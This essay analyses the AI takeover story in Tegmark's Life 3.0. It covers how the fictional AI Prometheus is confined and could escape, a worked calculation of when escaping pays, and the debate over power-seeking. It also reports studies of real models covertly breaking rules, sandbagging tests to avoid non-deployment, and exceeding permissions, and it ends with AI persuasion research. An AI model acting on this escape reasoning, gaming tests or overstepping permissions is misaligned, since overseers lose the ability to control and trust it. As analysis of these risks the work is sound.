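# "Prometheus Takes Over the World": the loss-of-control story in Max Tegmark's Life 3.0

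## The Omega Team story and why Tegmark rewrote it

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) is a book for general readers about where artificial intelligence (AI) may lead. Tegmark, a physicist who teaches at MIT, also heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank he co-founded to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. His book opens with a short story, "The Tale of the Omega Team", in which a secret company team uses an AI called Prometheus to take over the world. Chapter 4 retells the story, except that Prometheus gets free of the team and takes over for its own goals. This loss-of-control version makes little sense without the controlled takeover in the prelude.

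### The prelude

The Omegas, as their colleagues call them, work inside a company that makes its money from ordinary commercial AI. They are very close to building a general AI, though most of the staff regard them as dreamers who are decades away. Their CEO has picked them for idealism as well as talent, and they keep the work secret because they expect powerful governments to shut them down or steal the code. They go ahead because they believe that if they don't do it first, someone less idealistic will. Tegmark compares this to the reason many physicists joined the Manhattan Project.

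Prometheus lags far behind people in many skills, but the Omegas have made it exceptionally good at programming AI systems. They did this because they accept an argument that the British mathematician Irving Good published in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a still better machine. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", a rapid growth in machine intelligence in which each gain speeds the next. It would lead to superintelligence, or intelligence far beyond the human level. Good added that the machine would have to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and the loss-of-control branch of the story depends on this condition.

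The Omegas launch Prometheus on a Friday morning. It is slightly worse than they are at programming AI but vastly faster, and by the afternoon its redesigned versions have surpassed them. That night they use it to earn money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. They then start a media company to sell animated series that Prometheus creates, using fake suppliers and shell companies to hide where the series come from. The profits fund new technology. Engineers around the world work from research reports written by Prometheus, believing that human colleagues at other sites wrote them. The resulting batteries, solar panels, drugs and robots are startling advances, and they reach the market through firms that nobody traces to the Omegas.

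The Omegas turn to politics last. They set up free news channels and win the trust of each faction in each country before they begin to persuade. Support grows for seven slogans, including democracy, tax cuts, free trade and open borders, whose hidden purpose is to erode every existing centre of power. Parties that adopt them win landslides with candidates selected by Prometheus. Meanwhile, the Humanitarian Alliance, a charity supported by the Omegas' companies, takes over so much of what governments used to do that it effectively becomes a world government. Most voters feel that life is getting better. Tegmark ends the story with a single power running the planet, without revealing what the Omegas mean to do with it. *The Last Invention of Man*, the excerpt of the prelude published in Nautilus, closes with questions for readers about whether anything like this could happen and whether they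 would want it to.

### How the Omegas confine Prometheus

Throughout all this, the Omegas confine their AI by cutting it off from the internet and limiting what goes in and out. They do this because Prometheus keeps rewriting itself, and they do not know how its goals will change as it does. What they knew about the version they launched on Friday morning may not be true of the version running that night.

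The main system sits in an access-controlled room with no internet connection. It learns from a stored copy of much of the web, and its only output is messages and documents sent to a computer that the Omegas control. Programs that Prometheus writes for use elsewhere are harder to contain, because the Omegas cannot fully understand them and so cannot rule out that one would start copying itself across the internet. They run these programs inside a virtual machine, which is software that simulates a computer. This virtual machine, nicknamed Pandora's Box, simulates a very basic computer with no keyboard, screen or network. For a transcription job, it takes in one audio file and puts out one text document. After each job it wipes its memory and reinstalls the program, so that nothing inside can learn from one task to the next.

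These precautions cost the Omegas a great deal of money. A cybersecurity specialist on the team talks the others out of making computer games, which had seemed the obvious next product. A game with heavy graphics needs full access to the player's hardware, so it cannot run inside the box, and a curious player might take the code apart and find the box. The Omegas rule out most other software for the same reason. They settle on films because they consider them easy to understand and therefore safe. Later, fearing an escape, they hire human engineers rather than build robotic construction facilities that Prometheus could direct itself.

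The Omegas' test for safety is weaker than it looks, because an engineer can understand every line of a research report without knowing why its author wants the thing built. The Omegas block untrusted code but let out films, inventions and political advice, which have remade the world by the end of the prelude. In the part of chapter 4 headed "How to Break Out", Tegmark himself finds "several glaring security flaws" in the arrangement and thinks it highly likely that Prometheus would escape.

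### The place of the second version in chapter 4

Chapter 4, "Intelligence Explosion?", begins with what a takeover would require. Tegmark lists three steps:

1. Someone builds human-level AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine as capable as people across the board).
2. They use it to create superintelligence.
3. They use this superintelligence to take over the world, or unleash it and it does so itself.

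Tegmark claims only that each step is hard to dismiss. On the first, he grants at the end of chapter 3 that nobody can guarantee human-level AGI "in our lifetime—or ever", but adds that nobody has a watertight argument against it either. On the second, he reasons that such a machine could design better machines, up to limits set by physics that appear to be far above the human level. On the third, he argues by analogy that people dominate other animals by outsmarting them, so something smarter could dominate people. He calls these arguments "frustratingly vague and unspecific", so he turns to stories to supply the missing detail.

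Tegmark asks readers to return to the prelude, then varies it. He first asks how they feel about the Omegas succeeding. Then he supposes that their CEO has had the aims of a Hitler or a Stalin all along, or acquires them with power. Prometheus could read every message and watch every camera, and a compulsory "security bracelet" could punish or kill its wearer, without relying on human police who might refuse orders. In the next variation, armed agents storm the headquarters and seize the technology for a government, perhaps a foreign one, so the CEO's intentions no longer matter.

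Tegmark places the section titled "Prometheus Takes Over the World" after these scenarios. He notes there that all the earlier scenarios involved an AI under human control, and he retells the story from Prometheus's point of view. By this time, a reader who trusted the Omegas has lost confidence in their leader and in their hold on their own invention, and is readier to doubt the remaining assumption that anyone controls Prometheus at all. The order also presents loss of control as one bad outcome among several, since a human tyrant with an obedient Prometheus might be no better.

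### What Tegmark says the story is for

Tegmark places these plots at the fastest and most dramatic end of the range. He considers them among the most valuable to study, though not necessarily the most likely. He argues that unless people can convince themselves such a scenario is extremely unlikely, they need to understand it well enough to take precautions before it is too late. He explained the urgency in a podcast interview that Davey (2017) published as *Transcript*. People invented fire, got it wrong, and then invented the fire extinguisher, but he thinks they might not get a second attempt with superhuman AI.

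He also tells readers to take the plots "with a grain of salt" and promises to point out their flaws. He writes that they mainly show that "we're pretty clueless about what will and won't happen". Later in the chapter, he returns to their flaws and notes that all his scenarios so far share two features. They have a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to vastly above it in days rather than decades, and a unipolar outcome, in which a single entity controls the Earth. A fast takeoff makes a unipolar outcome easier because it can give someone a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take over before anyone can catch up. He borrows two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to discuss speed. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make an AI smarter at a given point, and a hardware overhang is computing power already in place that better software could use at once.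 He reports that experts disagree about both features, and he leaves the matter open.

Flaws in the Omegas' security make their success less likely and Prometheus's escape more likely. Doubts about a fast takeoff count against both outcomes.

Tegmark also uses the story to correct popular mistakes about AI risk. He opens the chapter by calling the gun-carrying robots of the *Terminator* films "really unrealistic and silly", and after Prometheus has won he goes through the myths that the plot contradicts. Prometheus caused trouble for people because it was "competent and didn't fully share their goals", which required neither malice nor consciousness. It had no robot body at first, and people could not simply switch it off. Whatever its final goals were, they led it to seek resources and freedom of action, which are called instrumental subgoals because they help with almost any final goal.

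The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* makes the same points with plainer examples. People building a hydroelectric dam may flood an anthill without hating the ants. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in the sense that it steers toward a target, which is the only sense that matters to the person it is chasing. A superintelligence with an internet connection but no body could pay or manipulate people to do physical tasks for it.

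The story illustrates well that a takeover without malice is a coherent idea, but it cannot show that a real machine's goals would diverge from its makers'. Tegmark warns readers not to attribute human emotions to Prometheus, yet his jokes sometimes encourage them to do so. He gives it "a tough childhood" and describes it after its escape as broke, homeless and alone.

Tegmark closes the chapter by rejecting the question "what will happen", because it treats the future as already fixed. He writes that the question would make sense if a superior alien civilisation were approaching, because people could do little about it. But people have great influence over AI because they build it, so he asks instead, "What future do we want?" In the interview that Davey published, he says that he doesn't tell people what to think, and he compares a society that imagines only disasters to a student whose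 career plan consists of possible accidents and illnesses.

### Reviewers on the use of fiction

Several reviewers compared the book to science fiction, and they disagreed about whether the resemblance was a fault. The Kirkus Reviews critic wrote that many of the detailed scenarios "read like science fiction". The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in a review reprinted by Gulf News as *We are ignoring the AI apocalypse*, thought that a forecast for 2050 that sounds like science fiction is probably wrong, but that one that doesn't is certainly wrong. He also credited Tegmark with dispelling the myth of the evil robot. Dan Falk, in Undark's *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia*, found the book "significantly more grounded" than Tegmark's previous one, on multiple universes. But Falk focused on topics such as robot judges and biased sentencing software and did not discuss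 the Omegas, so his praise is little help in judging the story.

A more serious worry is that a well-told plot can seem more likely than it is. The journalist James Bloodworth (2018), who likened the book to a novel by Philip K. Dick or Isaac Asimov, praised its projections as plausible because readers are "talked through the processes by which we might get there". But each added step makes a story easier to picture and less likely to come true as told. If each of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance of happening, given the ones before, all ten will happen only about 35 per cent of the time.

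Critics have pressed this point against later works. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls AI 2027, a much-discussed scenario of runaway AI, "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and argues that its force comes from narrative technique. He mostly praises its aim of stirring people to act, however. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by the AI company Mechanize, makes a similar complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that it offers parables instead of evidence.

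Tegmark is less exposed to this than his successors because he gives no date and does not present the plot as proof. He also invites readers to imagine other ways Prometheus could escape, so showing that one route would fail would not rule out the danger. The drawback is that no single flaw in the story could count as a refutation.

In New Left Review, Leonardo Impett calls the prelude "Asimov-esque" and criticises the book's case for taking superintelligence seriously as a technofuturist version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence makes belief the prudent bet, because the reward is infinite. The comparison only partly holds, because Pascal's argument works for any chance above zero, whereas Tegmark's fails if someone can show that a fast takeover is extremely unlikely. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark prefers the comparison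 with home insurance, which people buy against a risk below 1 per cent, and adds that he does not think the probability particularly small. But he is discussing the probability of building human-level AI and going beyond it, the first two of his three steps. He gives no figure for the third step, which is the subject of the stories.

Impett also objects that Tegmark "has no time for the computer engineer's practical difficulties". This is a fair criticism of the prelude, in which Prometheus completes its first redesign within an hour and the reader never learns how. The economist Robin Hanson focused his own critique on that sudden leap. Impett also doubts that a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter without touching it, but this objection looks less convincing now that language models trained largely on text can do so much.

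In *When Machines Run Amok*, his Wall Street Journal review of the book, Frank Rose (2017) wanted Tegmark to commit himself more. Rose finds that the exercise seems "divorced from reality" because Tegmark neither refutes nor champions most of his possible futures, though he grants that Tegmark means it as a challenge to readers to decide what they want. Tegmark's reticence is deliberate and suits a book meant to start a conversation. It serves the book's other aim less well, because someone deciding which precautions to fund needs at least a rough idea of which scenarios deserve them first, and Tegmark doesn't give odds for his stories. He does commit himself on one point that matters to the loss-of-control branch. He writes that Prometheus would probably try to break out even if it had no feelings about its captivity, and he bases this on an argument about goals that readers can assess apart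 from the plot.

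## Why Prometheus would want to leave

In the chapter 4 section "Why to Break Out", Tegmark argues that an AI built to help people might escape from them in order to help them. As Prometheus becomes superintelligent, it forms an accurate model of the world, including itself and the people who run it. It realises that they are less intelligent than it is, and that it understands their goals but doesn't necessarily share them.

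Tegmark then supposes that the Omegas have given Prometheus the good goal of helping humanity flourish, by some reasonable criterion, as fast as possible. The Omegas slow it down by insisting on staying in control. Prometheus doubled their money every eight hours at first, but their takeover then took years. Prometheus could finish much sooner on its own, which would also give outsiders less time to stop the plan. It therefore has a reason to leave even if it wishes the Omegas well.

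### The adult in the cell

Tegmark illustrates Prometheus's situation by asking readers to imagine that a disease has killed everyone over the age of five except them. A group of kindergartners has locked the surviving adult in a cell and told the adult to help humanity flourish. The adult could show the children how to plant food, but they won't open the door in case the adult refuses to go back in. The children can't use written instructions until someone teaches them to read. They also won't bring power tools to the cell for a lesson, because they can't tell whether the tools would help the adult escape. Tegmark bets that the adult would try to break out for the children's own good.

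The example is persuasive partly because readers already trust the adult, who is one of them. They also know that five-year-olds left alone will starve, so more children die the longer the adult stays locked up. The Omegas don't have the same reason to trust Prometheus, and in the prelude most people's lives are improving while it waits. The analogy shows that a well-meaning prisoner can have good reason to escape, but Prometheus's reason is much less urgent.

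Tegmark argues that Prometheus need not feel loyal to the Omegas just because they gave it its goal. People got their desire for sex from their genes because sex leads to reproduction, yet many who understand this use contraception. They are loyal to the goal itself and feel no duty to its source. The analogy is limited because natural selection has no foresight, whereas the Omegas can foresee an escape and could try to build in loyalty by making respect for their decisions part of the goal.

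### Where the argument comes from

Tegmark credits the reasoning to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and to Bostrom, among others. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro used the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it will resist anyone who tries to switch it off. It will also try to acquire resources and copy itself onto other machines, and it will treat any barrier as a problem to solve. Omohundro also expected such systems to study themselves closely, because a careless change to their own code could permanently alter their goals. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this logic, while adults in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to object.

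Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, separated the idea into two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same instrumental subgoals, including staying in existence, whatever their final goals. An agent that doesn't value its own survival still has a reason to survive if its goal lies in the future and it can help achieve that goal.

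Prometheus could want to leave without having emotions, though Tegmark allows that it might feel like "an unfairly enslaved god". Bostrom was wary of Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge like hunger. Most people have no drive to file a tax return, but they file one because the trouble from not filing would interfere with other things they want. Prometheus could likewise leave its server room because staying would interfere with its other goals.

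### When leaving pays

Whether leaving is the better plan depends on the odds, which Tegmark does not give, so the figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose Prometheus judges each plan by the years of human flourishing it produces over the next 50 years. If Prometheus stays, the Omegas' plan succeeds after 5 years with probability 0.9. If it gets out, its own plan succeeds after 1 year with probability 0.95. If it tries to get out and fails, there is no flourishing.

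| Choice | Chance of success | Years of flourishing if it succeeds | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.9 | 45 | 40.5 |
| Leave, if escape is certain | 0.95 | 49 | 46.55 |

Since escape is not certain, Prometheus has to multiply 46.55 by the chance that the attempt works. Leaving is better than staying only if that chance is above 40.5 ÷ 46.55, or about 87 per cent.

For a horizon of *H* years, the threshold is 0.9(*H* − 5) ÷ 0.95(*H* − 1). With a horizon of only ten years, the threshold is 53 per cent, so Prometheus might attempt an escape at little better than even odds. As the horizon lengthens, the four years saved matter less and the threshold rises towards 0.9 ÷ 0.95, or about 95 per cent, so a patient Prometheus would need to be nearly sure of escaping.

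The threshold also depends on how likely the Omegas' plan is to work and how they would react to a failed attempt. If their plan had only an even chance of working, the threshold over 50 years would drop to about 48 per cent. If they responded to a failed escape by tightening security and carrying on as before, Prometheus would lose nothing by trying.

So far the calculation ignores whether Prometheus has permission to leave. Suppose its goal counted an unauthorised exit as a loss equal to seven years of flourishing. Over 50 years, leaving would gain it only about six years of flourishing, so it would stay even if escape were certain. Over 1,000 years, it would gain more than 50 years of flourishing, and the same penalty would no longer be enough to make it stay.

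On these assumptions, the argument is strongest when escape is almost certain, speed is very valuable and the goal gives no weight to permission. Tegmark's story meets all three conditions, since he considers escape highly likely, writes speed into the goal and mentions no requirement to respect the Omegas' decisions. Omohundro had stressed the danger of such omissions in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), where the chess robot kills because nothing in its goal counts against murder.

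### Would most goals lead to power-seeking?

Omohundro and Bostrom make a broader claim than Tegmark needs for his benevolent Prometheus, since they apply the reasoning to almost any goal. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that it isn't always rational to pursue something that would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. For a superintelligence whose desires are picked at random, he finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more choices open later, but no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources.

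This result does not refute the story, because Tegmark specifies Prometheus's goal instead of drawing it at random. But Gallow's point about drawbacks still applies. Even if freedom would be useful to Prometheus, it might not have reason to try to escape, because the attempt could fail and staying could be nearly as good.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if power is useful for many goals and many agents seek some of it, a catastrophe requires agents that seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without obliterating all their rivals if they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.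 In the same way, Prometheus might choose to stay even if it were certain it could escape, provided it cared about enough other things.

Thorstad also criticises attempts to prove the broader claim mathematically. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, showed that in a range of situations, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. A reward function gives a score to each state an agent can be in. Shutdown is a single state with nothing after it, while staying on opens up many others. If someone shuffles the scores among the states, the highest score will usually land on a state the agent can reach only by staying on.

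Thorstad replies that real goals aren't produced by shuffling values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, most shuffles of his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. He also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where an agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the logic of the theorem, most agents would now go in and stay there. If so, engineers could easily keep agents harmless by adding a Dreamland. But if a clever agent would stay out because it sees that all those states are much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

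The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim. He agrees that the claim often yields no prediction, because without knowing an agent's goals one can't always say which of two options gives it more power. But he argues that it predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because most of them would be tempted to seek it whatever their goals. Prometheus is such an agent. Tarsney makes exceptions for agents that already have very good prospects without seeking power, and for cases where seeking it has serious drawbacks. The first exception could well apply to Prometheus, which is already reshaping the world through the Omegas.

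### Goals that include deference, and goals that change

The Omegas might avoid the problem by giving Prometheus a goal that includes deference to people. In chapter 7, Tegmark describes inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour and tries to satisfy those goals instead of its own. A machine unsure what its owner wants has an incentive to be cautious and find out. It should also accept being switched off, since being switched off would mean it had misunderstood its owner. A Prometheus built this way would treat the Omegas' refusal to release it as evidence that it should stay.

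That protection depends on the machine remaining unsure. The adult in the cell is certain that the children are wrong to keep the door locked, so their refusal to open it gives the adult no reason to reconsider. A superintelligence might become just as certain that the Omegas are wrong to confine it.

A machine may also understand a goal perfectly well without adopting it. Tegmark compares this to knowing exactly what one's least favourite politicians want without wanting it too. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that punishing power-seeking during training may not remove it. Seeking power often produces useful results that trainers reward, so a model may learn to do it discreetly. Omohundro was similarly pessimistic about making a machine averse to changing its own code, because it might build another machine to make the changes. His example is a stronger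 objection to banning one particular act than to giving a machine a goal that includes people's consent, because an agent that truly cared about consent would have no reason to look for a way round it.

Even if the Omegas gave Prometheus the right goal, it might not keep it. In chapter 7, Tegmark lists getting AI to retain its goals as a separate unsolved problem, because goals may change as understanding grows. He cites humans as a precedent, since people who understand their genes' "goal" of replication find it rather banal and easy to ignore. This is in tension with chapter 4, where Prometheus rewrites itself many times and keeps its goal of human flourishing throughout.

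Bostrom offers a reason why Prometheus might keep its goals. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has an incentive to protect them, though he allows for exceptions. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires agents to protect their goals. Rationality requires agents to pursue the goals they have, and an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has that goal. If they are right, nobody can be confident that Prometheus would leave in order to help people, or that it would help them once it was out. It might equally come to care more about their consent. This uncertainty weakens Tegmark's prediction, but it also gives the Omegas a better reason to keep Prometheus confined.

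### Do real models act against their makers' wishes?

A few years ago there was little evidence either way. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong but found no convincing example of a real system seeking power. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it will act when it has a task to finish.

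More recent studies have tested how models behave. In 2025 Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on 26 tests of whether a model secretly breaks a rule or hides what it is doing. OpenAI's o3 did so 13.0 per cent of the time and its smaller o4-mini 8.7 per cent. After the models were trained to reason about written safety rules, the rates fell to 0.4 and 0.3 per cent. Some serious cases remained, and the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be being tested, which could explain part of the improvement.

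In one test, documents given to o3 stated that a score above 50 per cent would prevent its deployment, and the model sometimes did badly on purpose. Its motive was hard to establish. The low scores look like an attempt to protect its own future, but the instructions also said that the testers wanted to see whether it could be deployed, so it may have been trying to give them the result it thought they wanted.

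OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, describes a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in the public product, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol's result fits Omohundro's prediction that a machine will treat limits as obstacles, but overstepping to finish a task is very different from seeking freedom or lasting power. Astra's perfect score is also less reassuring because Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reported that the model often recognises when it is being tested, and that Apollo therefore put little weight on its own results.

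The worked example shows another reason why good behaviour is hard to interpret. If an escape would probably fail, Prometheus should stay whether it respects the Omegas' wishes or is only waiting for better odds. Developers therefore can't tell which kind of model they have built from tests in which it has little chance of escaping.

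## How Prometheus takes over, compared with the Omegas' plan

Tegmark imagines that Prometheus might escape by winning over a grieving member of the team, exploiting a technical flaw or recruiting an outsider, though he thinks the real method would probably be one that nobody had foreseen. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), he pointed out that developers had already dropped the old advice to keep powerful AI off the internet. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* (July 2026), he called an experimental OpenAI agent a "canary in the coal mine" after it left a controlled test and broke into other companies' systems.

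### From borrowed computers to robot factories

The takeover itself fills a few paragraphs of chapter 4, under the heading "Postbreakout Takeover". Prometheus starts with no money, no supercomputer and no human helpers. It has prepared by writing software that gradually rebuilds its full mind on hacked computers around the world. It could steal its starting capital, but it doesn't need to, because it can earn money on Mechanical Turk as the Omegas did. After a day it has made its first million dollars, and it moves from the hacked computers to a rented cloud-computing facility.

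Next Prometheus makes and sells computer games, which bring in $250 million in the first week and $10 billion before long. The games also give it access to the data on players' machines and secretly use 20 per cent of the machines' processor time for its calculations. Tegmark puts the number of gamers in 2017 at a couple of billion, so a popular game would reach a large share of the world's computers.

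Prometheus hires people through shell companies and front organisations, and they don't know who their real employer is. The most important are the spokespeople who become the public faces of its businesses. They generally believe they work for a large corporate group, but Prometheus simulates almost everyone they meet by video, from the job interview to the board meeting. It also writes nearly all the legal documents, so it needs far fewer lawyers than the Omegas did.

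Meanwhile, Prometheus fills the internet with articles, comments, product reviews, patent applications, research papers and videos until it dominates discussion worldwide. Its robots soon make almost every product more cheaply than people can. Tegmark considers Prometheus unstoppable once it has self-contained, nuclear-powered robot factories in uranium mine shafts that nobody knows exist. The last sceptics do not admit that an AI has taken over until robots begin to settle the Solar System.

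Later in the chapter, Tegmark suggests that parts of the escaped Prometheus, which runs on computers all over the world, might turn against the rest, a problem the plot doesn't address. A message takes about 0.1 seconds to cross the Earth and return. To a small AI that performs an operation every billionth of a second, that delay would feel as long as four months does to a person. A planet-sized Prometheus therefore couldn't supervise its parts closely and would have to trust them to share its goals. Tegmark writes that Prometheus thought carefully about this before it escaped, but he doesn't explain what it decided. He concedes that nobody knows how large a system an AI could control.

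### The plan the Omegas rejected

The games business was the Omegas' idea. In the prelude, they estimate that Prometheus could make an addictive game in 24 hours with $1 million of cloud computing. They expect such a game to earn perhaps $250 million in a week, and a range of games to earn $10 billion before long. They drop the plan for fear that Prometheus will escape. In chapter 4, Prometheus earns exactly what they had forecast. It can do this because it no longer has to avoid products that might help it escape, not because it has become better at business.

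Most of Tegmark's growth figures are consistent with each other. For every dollar the Omegas spend on cloud computing, they earn more than two on Mechanical Turk. Customers pay after about eight hours, so the Omegas' money doubles three times a day. This eightfold daily increase is about 9 per cent an hour (1.09²⁴ ≈ 7.9). Turning $1 million into $250 million with a game takes about eight doublings (2⁸ = 256). The Omegas would have one day to make the game and a week to sell it, so their money would double about once a day, or grow about 3 per cent an hour. That is slower than Mechanical Turk, but the market for games is far bigger. The Omegas can make only about $1 million a day from small online tasks before they use up the supply and attract attention.

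The escaped Prometheus's first million is harder to explain. If it began with one dollar and doubled its money every eight hours, it would need 20 doublings, or nearly a week. To reach a million in one day at that rate, it would have to start with $125,000. A million in one day makes sense only because Prometheus uses hacked computers, which let it take on a great many Mechanical Turk tasks at once without first paying for computing. Tegmark jokes that it earns "an honest living" this way, though the computing power is stolen.

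### The Omegas' timetable

The Omegas choose films over games, which slows them down considerably. Their media company takes in $10 million a day within a month of launch and over $100 million a day after three months. This tenfold rise in two months means that revenue doubles about every 18 days, more than 50 times as long as their money took to double on Mechanical Turk. By their own forecast, a single game would have averaged about $36 million a day in its first week.

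The Omegas' next steps depend on what human workers can learn and build. Prometheus designs large data centres in full detail, using ordinary hardware, and the Omegas hire engineers to build them. Within two years, scientists working from its research reports produce better computer hardware than any before it. The Omegas keep this hardware secret and use it only to upgrade Prometheus. They add free news channels within the first year and begin political persuasion after about two years. Tegmark gives no date for the end of their takeover, but in chapter 4 he writes that it took "many years".

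Tegmark gives no end date for the second takeover either. He calls it the Omega plan "on steroids" and "much faster", so readers can compare how the two versions begin but not how long they last. The later stages might not speed up as much as the early ones, because an escaped Prometheus would still need people, or machines people had made, to build the first robot factories before robots could end its dependence on human workers.

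| | Controlled-takeover branch | Loss-of-control branch |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Omegas, with advice from Prometheus | Prometheus |
| Starting resources | A custom-built computer cluster, shell companies and thousands of false Mechanical Turk accounts | Hacked computers and software for rebuilding itself |
| Income | About $1 million a day from Mechanical Turk, then media revenue of $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million a day after three | $1 million after a day, then $250 million from games in a week and $10 billion before long |
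| Human helpers | The team itself, plus engineers, scientists, journalists and many lawyers, most of whom know nothing of Prometheus | Spokespeople and other staff who don't know that they work for an AI, with far fewer lawyers |
| Technology released | Only what the Omegas feel they understand and trust, with no highly intelligent robots | Anything that Prometheus understands and trusts, including such robots |
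| Speed | Better hardware within two years, persuasion from about year two, "many years" in all | "Much faster", with no end date |
| Final goal | Unknown | Unknown |

Tegmark writes that he doesn't know the Omegas' goal, and later writes much the same about Prometheus. A few pages earlier he supposed that Prometheus wanted humanity to flourish, but he doesn't rely on this when he describes the takeover.

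### Is it safer if people are in charge?

The controlled takeover looks reassuring mainly because the prelude presents the Omegas as idealists. Under a tyrannical CEO, the result could be a police state that Tegmark thinks would be virtually impossible to overthrow. The CEO also wouldn't need to spend years winning elections. Tegmark notes that a leader who cared less about public approval could have Prometheus design weapons his opponents didn't understand.

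People who study AI risk call this kind of takeover an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Plotters have usually needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order or warn somebody. An AI that did these people's work would remove that check. The Omegas still need many workers, but they weaken the check by keeping them ignorant of the plan, so an engineer who thinks she is building an ordinary data centre has no reason to object.

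A human takeover could also make an AI takeover more likely. People who use an AI to seize power have to trust it, and they can't easily ask others to monitor it without revealing the plot. The Omegas come to depend on Prometheus, which writes their growth plan, advises them on which politicians to expose and whom to bribe, and picks the candidates who win power. If it had aims of its own, it could pursue them through its advice without escaping. Tegmark also imagines a version in which the Omegas deliberately release Prometheus because they are confident that its goals match theirs and will continue to do so.

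If Prometheus took over the world for the Omegas and then obeyed them, that would be some evidence that they had built it well. But they would get this evidence only after Prometheus had the power to disobey, when it would be too late to do anything if it did.

Still, a takeover run by people has some advantages for everyone else. It takes years and involves thousands of workers, so a journalist, a government or a member of the team has more chances to expose it. A human ruler also shares people's basic physical needs, including oxygen. In his 2023 article, Tegmark suggests that a superintelligence might remove the oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, though he thinks people would more likely die out from a side effect they couldn't predict. Human control therefore gives some protection against extinction, but very little against permanent tyranny.

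### Could Prometheus persuade the world?

The Omegas' plan depends on persuading voters in country after country. Besides news, they offer online courses that Prometheus tailors to each student. They use some of these courses to build "persuasion sequences", in which each video shifts the viewer's opinion a little and makes the next video more appealing. When Tegmark wrote this, little was known about how well AI could persuade people, but researchers have since tested this directly.

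Current models are very good at persuading people in short conversations. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a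 conversation on an unrelated topic, talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. This makes the stage in which Prometheus floods the internet with its own writing somewhat more plausible, although reading scattered posts is very different from talking with someone who answers every objection.

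But the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on giving was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The Omegas would have to keep repeating their message, which they could do because they own many of the channels people watch every day.

Hidden persuasion of the kind the Omegas use has been much less effective. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Kalla and two co-authors randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden argument moved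 opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because people don't have to sit through a chatbot's argument.

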